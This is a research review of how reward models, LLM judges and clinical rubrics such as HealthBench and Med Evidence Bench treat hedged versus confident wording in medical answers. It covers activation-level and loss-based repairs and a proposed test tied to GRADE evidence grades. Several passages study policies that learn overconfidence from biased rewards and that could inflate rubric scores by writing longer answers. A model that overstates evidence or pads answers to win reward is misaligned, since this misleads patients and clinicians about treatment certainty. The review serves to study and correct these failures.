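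For a reward model, the direction of grading errors matters more than their number. In *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, ChatGPT-4o rated the risk of bias in 84 trials that Cochrane reviewers had assessed. It never confused low risk with high risk, but it gave a high-risk rating to 19 of the 52 trials that the reviewers had rated "some concerns". One possible cause is that RoB 2 rates a whole trial as high risk if any single aspect is high risk, so one overly harsh judgement can change the overall rating. Most of the trials came from one review of exercise for Parkinson's disease, so the rate of these errors may differ elsewhere.

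If an error like this moves a few large trials into the high-risk group, it can push the evidence past Core GRADE's cut-off for rating down and turn a moderate rating into a low one. A policy trained on that lower rating would learn to write "may" where the reviewers wrote "probably".

Human reviewers aren't a very consistent standard either. For *ROBoto2* (2025), a tool in which a language model suggests RoB 2 answers, two experts independently answered 440 questions about 20 papers. Both saw the model's suggestions, yet their kappa was only 0.40. Low agreement between a model and one reviewer may therefore be due as much to the reviewer as to the model. Published conclusions also need some caution. *Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026) found that papers in this field often describe models as performing well and nearly ready for use, and recommended clearer reporting and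 stronger safeguards.

### Smaller questions for the verifier

Models do much better when each question has a yes-or-no answer. *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* reports that a language model rating the quality of systematic reviews on yes-or-no items had a kappa above 0.60 on every item. When the researchers repeated the assessment 60 times, the model gave the same answers every time on 18 of the 27 items.

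The wording of checklist items also affects how closely models agree with experts. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on a 21-item checklist for reporting a type of statistical study. Agreement with human experts ranged from about 10% on the worst item to very high on the best. The worst items tended to be vague or to depend on the answer to an earlier one. Agreement rose after the researchers replaced vague terms with things a reader could observe in the text, split items that asked two questions, and removed "if so" follow-ups. This was a reporting checklist and not GRADE, but the same approach would suit a rubric. For example, "Rates imprecision correctly", which requires the verifier to grade, could be replaced with "States that the confidence interval includes both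 an important benefit and an important harm". The verifier would then only have to read, provided that whoever writes the rubric has already checked the interval.

The GRADE Working Group is taking a similar approach with its own software. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, a tool that applies explicit decision rules to each domain under human supervision. The group has a first version and is testing its rules and interface before seeking formal approval. It plans to add generative AI later. Guyatt's group, which is building a separate tool for Core GRADE, wrote in a January 2026 article for the EBHC Conference that language models cannot yet replace the deliberation that GRADE requires.

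One advantage of a rule-based tool for a guideline-anchored reward is that anyone who disputed a grade could see which rule produced it. The tool could also supply grades for questions no panel has covered. For those grades, the rubric should record that a tool, not a panel, assigned them, so the developer can give them less weight or have an expert review them first.

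## Experiments on reward models: is confident wording paid more?

A rubric can state the evidence grade for its verifier to check, but a preference-trained reward model is given no explicit rule for how much to reward confident wording. Researchers can measure the effect of that wording by changing only how confident an answer sounds and comparing the two versions' scores.

### The same answer, with and without doubt

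Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran this test on five reward models with about 27,000 questions from four sets, covering school mathematics, 57 academic subjects, trivia with plausible wrong answers, and mixed reasoning tasks. Each answer came in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U the added doubt, they argue that an unbiased reward model that is capable at the task should rank the four versions like this:

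$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

If an answer expresses doubt, a reward model should score it somewhat lower when it is correct, since doubt makes it less useful, and higher when it is wrong, since a reader is then less likely to act on it. Doubt should never lower a correct answer's score below that of a wrong answer.

All five reward models violated this ranking. The table gives averages over the four question sets, before and after a repair described below. The first pair of columns shows how often a hedged wrong answer outscored the same answer stated without hedging (ideally 100% of the time). The second pair shows how many percentage points of accuracy a reward model lost when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not.

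| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer wins, before | After | Accuracy lost, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

The average loss was 22.6 points. Skywork-Llama-8B led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time, yet on the mathematics questions it scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, lost the least, partly because it was already poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The one exception to the general pattern was on the trivia set, where the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher in 62.6% of cases.

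The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question, so it was mostly a fixed deduction for the hedging phrase. When Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it scored the correct answer higher without a hedge than with one 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the question set. When it had ranked them wrongly, it still did so 87% to 100% of the time.

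### Removing the hedging direction

The repair works on the reward model's activations. Fein and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of many hedged answers and many flat ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ along which hedging moves the activations. They then subtracted from each answer's activations $h$ the part that lies along $p$:

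$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component along $p$. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose a hedge moves the activations 2 units along $p$, and each unit lowers the score by 1.5. The hedge then lowers the score by 3 points, which gives the unhedged answer a 95% chance of winning under the preference formula. After the subtraction, movement along $p$ no longer affects the score.

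The repair needed no retraining and only about 500 examples from most question sets. It cut the average loss of accuracy to about zero, and average accuracy on a separate benchmark of answer quality stayed at 70.1%. Some sensible differences also reappeared. The repaired Skywork-Llama-8B scored the flat correct answer higher in 59% to 74% of cases where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and in 23% to 51% of cases where it had not.

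For evidence grades, though, the repair solves only half of the problem, because it subtracts the same direction whatever the question is about. If "may" also moves the activations along $p$, the repaired model will stop penalizing "may" whether the evidence is weak or strong. That is better than a reward that pushes every answer towards flat assertion. But a policy learns to match its wording to the evidence only if a mismatch lowers its reward, and the subtraction doesn't add that penalty.

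### Confidence labels

An earlier experiment used numbers instead of phrases. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of existing answers. When one copy of an answer had a score of 7 or more and another had 3 or less, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. They also found that models trained on such rewards gave themselves high confidence scores far more often than before.

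Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs. One fine-tunes the reward model on sets of four texts: a preferred answer with a high and a low confidence score, and a rejected answer with both. The loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(c_{\text{high}}) - r(c_{\text{low}})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(w_{\text{low}}) - r(w_{\text{high}})\big)$$

where $c$ is the preferred answer, $w$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the same S-shaped function that turns a score gap into a probability in the preference formula. The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of the good answer and lowers that of the bad one. On school mathematics, a model trained with the repaired reward had a gap between confidence and accuracy 6.4 points smaller than with the ordinary reward, and was 2.7 points more accurate.

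The other repair leaves the reward model alone. It scores the answer with the confidence number removed, compares that score with a running average, and adjusts it:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the answer's score without the confidence number, $\bar r$ is the running average and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets 2.8 for stating 90% confidence and 1.2 for stating 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 for stating 90% and 0.8 for stating 10%. High stated confidence therefore raises the reward for any answer that the reward model scores above average, even a fluent falsehood that it has overrated.

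Fein and colleagues repeated the label test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models tended to score certain numbers higher. For each correct answer, they found the label that earned the highest score, then checked whether that label was more often "high" on questions where the reward model had picked the correct answer. The correlation was initially 0.35 at most (Skywork-Llama-8B) and about zero for DeBERTa. Removing the label directions raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where the labels had carried real information. Subtracting the directions at half strength did not cause such a drop.

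These labels concern model confidence, like the rewards of Damani and colleagues, and not the certainty of the evidence.

### Where the penalty comes from

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay, argues that raters reward confident fluency and penalise admissions of doubt. Reward models could plausibly learn both preferences from raters, but the data support the penalty for doubt better than the reward for confidence.

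Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave the DeBERTa reward model questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings, with no words of certainty or doubt, scored highest, at 4.03 on average. Openings with certainty words such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt scored −1.86.

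They then looked at four sets of preference data behind that reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and certainty words appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose doubtful texts 9% less often than plain ones. These differences are small compared with the penalties Fein and colleagues measured, and they come from ordinary texts that differ in many ways besides hedging.

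One of those other differences is probably correctness. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. Raters who penalize errors will therefore penalize hedged answers more often, even if they don't object to hedging. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to treat hedging as a sign of a bad answer, and rely on it most where it hasn't learned the facts. Hedging is a poor sign of error even in these answers, since 75.3% of the wrong ones contained no hedge. It would also mislead in medicine, because a Cochrane summary full of "may" is no more likely to be wrong than one without it.

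The two explanations call for different remedies. If raters dislike expressions of uncertainty, developers need to train the raters. If hedging merely correlates with errors, developers need preference data that includes some pairs in which the appropriately hedged answer is right and the confident one is wrong.

### Language models as judges

A rubric's verifier may have the same bias, even when it is given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judge received the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and marked the candidate right or wrong. On correct answers written by GPT-4, adding expressions of doubt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 92.7% to 73.7%, and that of the much smaller Llama-3-8B from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy barely changed. Some of the added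 phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", were strong enough that a judge could reasonably read them as declining to answer.

Hedges barely affected human judges who had the same reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them. Only nine people took part, on 100 questions, but the result suggests that annotators stop using tone as a clue when they have a standard to check against. A developer collecting preferences about health answers could show annotators the relevant GRADE table next to each pair.

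More recent judges do better, at least on longer texts. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of real answers that people had ranked and had a language model make the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts flipped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped 5.9% of them, and Prometheus-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, flipped 68.4%. The study also tested three reward models that were the same as, or closely related to, ones Fein and colleagues tested. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models flipped 6% to 7% of their correct verdicts, and the AllenAI model flipped 20.7%.

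Those rates look mild compared with a loss of 22.6 points. Longer answers give a reward model more text to judge than one prefixed sentence does. The rewriting also relied on certainty words such as "undoubtedly", which the earlier capital-city test suggests don't raise the reward. A second language model also discarded pairs whose ranking no longer seemed right after the rewrite, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

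The same study trains judges to ignore assertiveness, which it classes as irrelevant to the task. That is sensible for trivia but would be a mistake for health answers, where the difference between "reduces" and "may reduce" is part of the claim. A judge trained to ignore assertiveness could learn to ignore that difference too.

Reviews of medical judges don't yet adequately address this problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that judges often confuse surface presentation with substance. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sets three tests that every medical judge should pass before use, covering bias from answer order, scoring scale and length. A judge could pass all three and still give answers lower scores for hedging with words like "may".

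### Rewards that set a price on certainty words

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) found no significant increase in the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy after training with a reward for certainty, although such a reward should make a model overconfident. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The reward gave 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, subtracted 1 for contradicting it, gave 0.2 for hedging, and added up to 0.5 for certainty words. On 1,000 test questions, the average gap rose from 0.097 to 0.103 (p = 0.38).

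This is weak evidence about certainty words either way. The reward covered agreement and assurance together, so their effects could not be separated even if the change had been larger. Training was short, and in two of three sample prompts the starting model had corrected the planted error. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, not from its wording. DeVilling explains why that matters with the example of a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 questions and gets 35 right. Its numbers are perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", readers don't learn that there is a 30% chance of error. A cleaner experiment would reward only certainty words and then measure the wording.

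Other developers deliberately penalize hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images and tries to discourage captions that avoid errors by being vague. Each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with length multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges leave 61% of it. That may be fair for captions, but a correct summary of a treatment with low-certainty evidence on five outcomes needs "may" or its equivalent five times. A penalty that counts hedges regardless of the evidence could remove a large part of that summary's reward.

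### How people rate hedged health answers

The closest health study is *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), which showed 115 lay people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Eight answers were worded confidently and seven tentatively. Tone made little difference, and participants generally found the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative. Accuracy mattered much more, with trust 2 points lower for inaccurate answers on a seven-point scale. Even so, 36% accepted the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision as accurate.

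That is mildly reassuring about raters, but the study can't isolate the effect of tone. The answers differed in content as well as wording, everyone could see them in the same order, and the researchers judged accuracy themselves without a clinician. Participants also rated one answer at a time, while preference data come from choices between two answers, which make a difference in tone easier to notice.

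Outside health, hedging can make people less likely to accept good advice. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI partner hedged whenever its estimates were uncertain. When it was right but hedged, people's acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, though there were only 13 such turns. If a developer treated acceptance as approval, the reward for these hedged answers would fall too.

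There is even less evidence from clinicians. DeVilling cites a 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's replies to physicians' replies on a public forum, but nobody independently checked the accuracy of either. Those preferences could be used as training data, and they could include a preference for confident wording. But the replies also differed in length, warmth and much else, so the comparison can't show how much confident wording affected the choices.

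### A test with warranted wording

Nearly all of these experiments use the speaker's own doubt, such as "I'm not sure", on questions with a known answer. Doubt is never part of the correct answer to such questions, so the ideal ranking of Fein and colleagues rightly puts the version without it first. When the evidence is of low certainty, the version that states this uncertainty should come first. For example, "Stockings reduce leg swelling on long flights" overstates what the trials show, and the accurate sentence is "low-certainty evidence suggests that stockings reduce leg swelling".

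Reward models might score the two kinds of hedge alike, or they might score the second kind highly because it resembles careful medical writing. We can't tell which from the existing results, particularly because earlier research summarised in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people's reactions to a chatbot's doubt depend heavily on the phrasing. Nobody seems to have published a test of how medical reward models score wording that expresses a warranted level of certainty.

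Such a test would be cheap. The Cochrane review of compression stockings, with its different grades for different outcomes, suits it well. Two of those outcomes get the same four answers:

| Wording | Clots without symptoms (high certainty) | Leg swelling (low certainty) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Stockings reduce these clots. | Stockings reduce swelling. |
| Strong evidence | High-certainty evidence shows that stockings reduce these clots. | High-certainty evidence shows that stockings reduce swelling. |
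| Weak evidence | Low-certainty evidence suggests that stockings reduce these clots. | Low-certainty evidence suggests that stockings reduce swelling. |
| Personal doubt | I'm not entirely sure, but stockings reduce these clots. | I'm not entirely sure, but stockings reduce swelling. |

The second and third rows matter most because they have the same length and both mention evidence, so neither length nor a preference for scientific vocabulary can explain a difference in their scores. The "strong" sentence should score higher for clots, and the "weak" one for swelling. The other two rows connect the test to everyday answers and to the earlier experiments.

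For each outcome, let $d$ be the score of the "weak evidence" answer minus that of the "strong evidence" answer. The quantity of interest is

$$D = d_{\text{low}} - d_{\text{high}}$$

A reward model that penalizes the word "low" regardless of the grade has the same negative $d$ for both outcomes, so $D$ is zero. A positive $D$ means that the score depends on the grade, but that isn't enough for training. If $d$ were −1.2 for clots and −0.5 for swelling, $D$ would be 0.7, yet the "strong evidence" answer would still score higher for both outcomes, and a policy would learn to write it for both. The reward encodes the grade only if $d$ is negative for clots and positive for swelling.

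Researchers should run every comparison twice, once with the question alone and once with the Cochrane table in the prompt. If a reward model fails only without the table, it lacks information that a developer can supply, but if it fails both times, it has a bias that looking up the grade won't fix. About 200 claims at each grade would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from chance. Researchers should draw the claims from many reviews and phrase each hedge in several ways.

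Clinicians could choose between the same pairs, with half of the clinicians shown the grade. If those who couldn't see the grade picked the "strong evidence" sentence for swelling, ordinary preference data would train a reward model to prefer it too. The pairs could also be used to retrain any reward model that failed, because Leng and colleagues' loss needs only a label for which version should score higher, and the published grade provides that label.

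## Clinical evaluations: what the scoring criteria reward

A rubric lists what it rewards, unlike a preference-trained reward model, whose criteria can't be read directly. The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, each ending with a message that the model under test has to answer. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months, and Gumus reports 48,562 physician-written criteria.

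Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and the score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the positive points available, with a minimum of zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the example of a doctor whose haemophilia patient keeps bleeding into a joint while blood pressure falls. An answer earns 10 points for telling the doctor, in its first sentence or two, to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the doctor to emergency help. The answer they tested mentioned fluids but met none of the other expectations, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, which counts as zero.

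Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals, global health and "responding under uncertainty". Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Accuracy includes expressing doubt when the evidence is unclear or still changing. Physicians wrote most criteria to fit one particular conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 criteria to grade Google's AI summaries, and 85% of them were specific to one conversation. The rest came from 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations.

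### What the uncertainty criteria ask for

According to Ravichandran and colleagues, the uncertainty theme tests whether a model expresses doubt when faced with either of two different problems, an ambiguous clinical situation or weak medical evidence. In their example, a user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information. One criterion gives 5 points for "appropriate hedging or conditional responses for uncertain areas", and another gives 5 for answering the query and recommending professional advice. The answer, which got full marks, said that it couldn't diagnose a headache from so little information, listed some possible causes and suggested seeing a professional.

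The doubt in that answer is about one patient. Even if all the trials of headache treatments were excellent, hedging would still be right. The criterion therefore rewards appropriate model confidence and does not assess the certainty of the evidence.

The criteria for a question about saffron tea for mild depression come closer to grading evidence. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a paper on training with rubrics, lists some of them for a user who wants a definitive statement that the tea works. An answer loses 10 points for saying that the tea is as effective as other antidepressants. It earns 8 for explaining that the tea may support mood but isn't enough on its own, and 7 for discussing the trials while "preserving uncertainty about treatment effects". The last criterion concerns the evidence, but an answer could earn the 7 points by saying that saffron *probably* helps, that it *may* help, or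 that the evidence is very uncertain. GRADE uses these phrases for three different levels of certainty. A policy trained on this criterion would learn to hedge about saffron without learning how much hedging the evidence warrants.

None of the criteria printed in these papers includes a guideline grade. The 34 consensus criteria cannot state the grade of a particular treatment because the same text has to work for many conversations. A criterion written for one conversation could state a grade, but nobody appears to have published a count of those that do. *Health-SCORE*, which offers a reusable list of criteria for health answers, calls for a response "according to the latest clinical guidelines" but does not specify the guideline, year or grade, so the verifier has to supply all three from memory.

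HealthBench does have something like a coarse grade, in its tags. For 711 of the questions, physicians agreed on whether there was uncertainty that more information could reduce, only uncertainty that it couldn't (real medical ambiguity), or none. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, checked how often physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion:

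| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could reduce | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed more when facts about the patient were missing, but not when the medical question had no clear answer. This is encouraging for efforts to reward wording that matches the strength of the evidence, though it is easier to agree that an answer contains a hedge than that it should have said "may" instead of "probably".

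A developer could already use the tags to reward hedging on the ambiguous questions and penalise it on the questions with no uncertainty. A policy that hedged on every question would then lose points on the second group. This would be a two-level version of the matching loss, with physicians' opinion in place of the published grade.

Other rubrics disagree about what good hedging is. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5. A generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" gets a 2, and an answer needs confidence "proportionate to the available evidence" to get a 4. The same hedge earns credit in *Health-SCORE*, which has a criterion for suggesting a healthcare provider. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark with 23 criteria, scores agreement with guidelines separately from the handling of evolving evidence. An answer can therefore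 earn points for the right recommendation and still lose some for overstating the evidence for it.

### What agreement with physicians proves

OpenAI also asked physicians to mark answers against the consensus criteria to test the grader. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Nearly all cases have judgements from two physicians, who disagreed 22.5% of the time. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. If they had marked at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of cases, so their actual agreement corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4.

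Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in marks, so a few harsh or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians disagreed least on the uncertainty theme (19.2%) and most on context-seeking (30.0%).

GPT-4.1's grades agreed with the physicians' with a macro-F1 of 0.709 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"). Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.

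Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that medical AI neglects what happens to patients, object that this says little about accuracy. They took the 5,105 cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 had judged whether an answer was free of factual errors:

| | Both physicians: no errors | Physicians split | Both physicians: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: no errors | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
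| GPT-4.1: errors | 221 | 208 | 205 |

All three agreed in 3,380 cases, or 66%. If they were right in those cases and GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the others, its accuracy would be 66% and the average physician's about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was instead right in all the others, its accuracy would be 100% and the average physician's about 79%. Nothing in the data rules out either extreme, because HealthBench has no standard of truth apart from what clinicians think. Mutisya and colleagues objected to expert opinion on similar grounds.

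In the same counts, GPT-4.1 passed 93% of the answers in which both physicians found no errors and 55% of those in which both found errors. If this criterion were used as a reward, an accurate answer would therefore gain, on average, only about 39% of the criterion's weight over an inaccurate one, even leaving out the cases on which physicians split. Much of the problem is probably that the grader has to find any mistake in an answer without being told what is true. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a current one might catch more errors.

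### HealthBench Professional and recent scores

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 companion to HealthBench, has 1,135 criteria and 525 conversations started by medical professionals. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria that concern clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document. They see this as a weakness. Large studies have found that doctors follow guidelines in only 55% to 60% of actual care, so physicians who write criteria at a desk may be deferring to documents instead of drawing on their experience.

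This helps with building a guideline-anchored reward, because a developer could attach a source and a date to most of these criteria without rewriting them. Adding the evidence grade would take more work. Kaul and Khurshid traced the criteria to text, not to ratings, and a passage that recommends a drug may not include a rating of how certain the evidence is.

Recent scores leave plenty of room for improvement. On the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations, Ravichandran and colleagues list 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.40 for GPT-5.1 and 0.42 for GPT-5.2. Dr. Info, their own company's search-based assistant, scored 0.68 in February 2026. Newer models have since replaced all three GPT versions. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) also found HealthBench among the hardest open-ended tests in *Medmarks*, their suite of 30 medical benchmarks. They replaced GPT-4.1 with the cheaper GPT-5 mini as grader,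 so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Dr. Info scored 0.73 on accuracy and 0.58 on completeness. The accuracy score combines getting the facts right with expressing doubt where the evidence is unclear, so a model could raise it by improving either one. A higher total score therefore doesn't mean that a model words its answers more accurately.

### Criteria with a source attached

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) present Med Evidence Bench, which they designed so that outsiders could audit its scores. Physicians wrote the criteria and linked every criterion containing a medical claim to a supporting passage in a dated version of a source. The sources come from a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents. An AI agent checked that each passage applied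 to the patient in the question, and physicians reviewed what it flagged.

Each record has separate fields for the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation, where the source gives them. Zhao and colleagues didn't infer either from the type of document. They also wrote the criteria to preserve differences in certainty, such as those between "suggestive of", "highly suspicious for" and "diagnostic of".

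The benchmark has 1,536 items, all in Chinese, at three levels. Ten models took it, eight general ones and two medical ones.

| Level | Items | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a recommendation | 0.975–0.997 |
| Stated scenarios | 852 | A clinical question with the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
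| Laboratory records | 365 | A full laboratory report, with the problem left unstated | 0.182–0.447 |

The score is the share of available points that a model earns, with a gate for serious errors:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[E_i = 0]\, P_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

$P_i$ is the number of points earned on item $i$, $D_i$ is the number available, and $E_i$ is the penalty for any listed safety-critical error. A single such error cancels all the points for the item. Physicians could list presenting conditional evidence as a definitive diagnosis as one of these errors, so the benchmark has a limited version of the gate on overclaiming described in the theory section. But it has no separate score for stated certainty, so the results don't show how often the models overstated the evidence.

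The multiple-choice results show that the models knew the guidelines, but they would be useless for training. Even the worst model answered 311 of the 319 questions correctly, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct. Eight of the ten models did worse on laboratory records than on stated scenarios, but the two levels also differ in format and in what the criteria cover, so the drop doesn't measure difficulty alone. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, did better on records (0.447) than on scenarios (0.363).

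Zhao and colleagues divided the laboratory items into six stages and had three senior physicians mark one model's answers to 159 of the items. The kappa column shows how closely each physician agreed with the other two. A fourth physician settled their disagreements.

| Stage | Mean score of the ten models | Physicians' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant findings | 0.770 | 0.67–0.85 |
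| Calculating an index or score | 0.392 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Matching the findings to evidence | 0.165 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.366 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.160 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Avoiding listed serious errors | 0.955 | 0.81–0.94 |

The score for matching evidence was low, at 0.165, but the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case, not for sources. To meet the matching criteria, an answer had to state the rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, which suggests that models often used a rule without citing it. An answer based on an equivalent international guideline may also have received no credit.

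Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is a good reason to want sources, but the prompt should then include a request for them. Repeating the test with that request would show how much of the low score arises because models don't usually cite sources unless asked. The prompt may also have lowered the score for recommendations. In a related experiment, the standard instruction was "Please interpret the report", which isn't clearly a request for next steps.

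The automatic grader, gpt-oss-120b, had a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority vote of the three physicians. This isn't directly comparable with HealthBench's 0.709, because a majority vote removes some of the noise in individual marks. But individual physicians also agreed better here, averaging 0.904. Narrow criteria tied to a passage probably increase agreement, although some tasks, such as calculating an index, would produce high agreement under any rubric.

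Even on applying evidence, where physicians agreed least, the grader made few enough errors that a criterion would keep 70% to 76% of its intended effect as a reward, compared with 39% for HealthBench's factual-accuracy criterion. The two figures come from different graders and different questions, so the gap can't all be attributed to the sources. It still fits the principle that a verifier should work from supplied text rather than from memory. The low agreement among physicians remains a concern, because deciding whether evidence fits a patient is close to what GRADE raters do when they assess indirectness.

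### Longer answers score higher

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could raise its score by writing more. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 of the open-ended items. The median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,500 for the other. Both models' scores rose, by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters. The average score on laboratory records was 0.29, so the average gain from an extra 1,000 characters equals a fifth of that score.

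The longer answers may have been better, because the instruction to give detail changed their content as well as their length, and a fuller interpretation can legitimately meet more criteria. The result is still a problem if the score is used as a reward. Each claim a policy adds might meet a criterion, and an overstated claim loses no points unless the criteria list that particular error.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for length with a small charge:

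$$S' = \mathbb{1}[E=0]\,\max\big(0,\; S - 0.0000575\,(L - L_0)\big)$$

where $S$ is the answer's score, $L$ its length in characters and $L_0$ the median length for that level, 1,730 for laboratory records. An answer of 2,730 characters that scored 0.40 would fall to 0.34. The correction left the ranking of models on laboratory records unchanged and altered the one for stated scenarios slightly.

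In training, such a length penalty would hardly discourage honest hedging, because forty characters about the certainty of the evidence would lower the score by only 0.002. But the slope of 0.058 per 1,000 characters came from two models instructed to write more. A policy that learned which additions raise the score might gain much more per character.

### Matching the conclusion of a systematic review

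Another kind of evaluation uses a published review as the answer key. For *Can large language models match the conclusions of systematic reviews?*, Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. As Gumus describes it, the model receives the studies behind a review and has to reach the review's conclusion by picking one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain or insufficient evidence. The score counts exact matches. Gumus reused these five classes.

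This format tests certainty only at the bottom of the scale. If a review finds that a treatment lowers the risk of a disease, "lower" is the right answer whether the certainty is high or low. A model that ignored the quality of the trials would lose points only when the trials were so weak that the review called the effect uncertain.

Gumus's results show how much a test of direction alone can miss:

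| | Wrong direction of effect | Wording didn't match the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the Cochrane review (639 answers) | 0% | 21% |
| Agent never retrieved it (114 answers) | 20% | 54% |

Without the review, agents still got the direction right four times out of five, but worded the certainty correctly less than half the time. Harder questions may again explain part of the gap.

The direction of an effect can also be ambiguous. For 15 of Gumus's 65 questions, the review's estimate and its wording support different answers, for example when a statistically clear reduction is too small to matter to patients. An answer key with one word per question would mark a reasonable answer wrong. Gumus therefore listed the acceptable phrasings for each of these questions, which is practical for a set of 65 but laborious for thousands.

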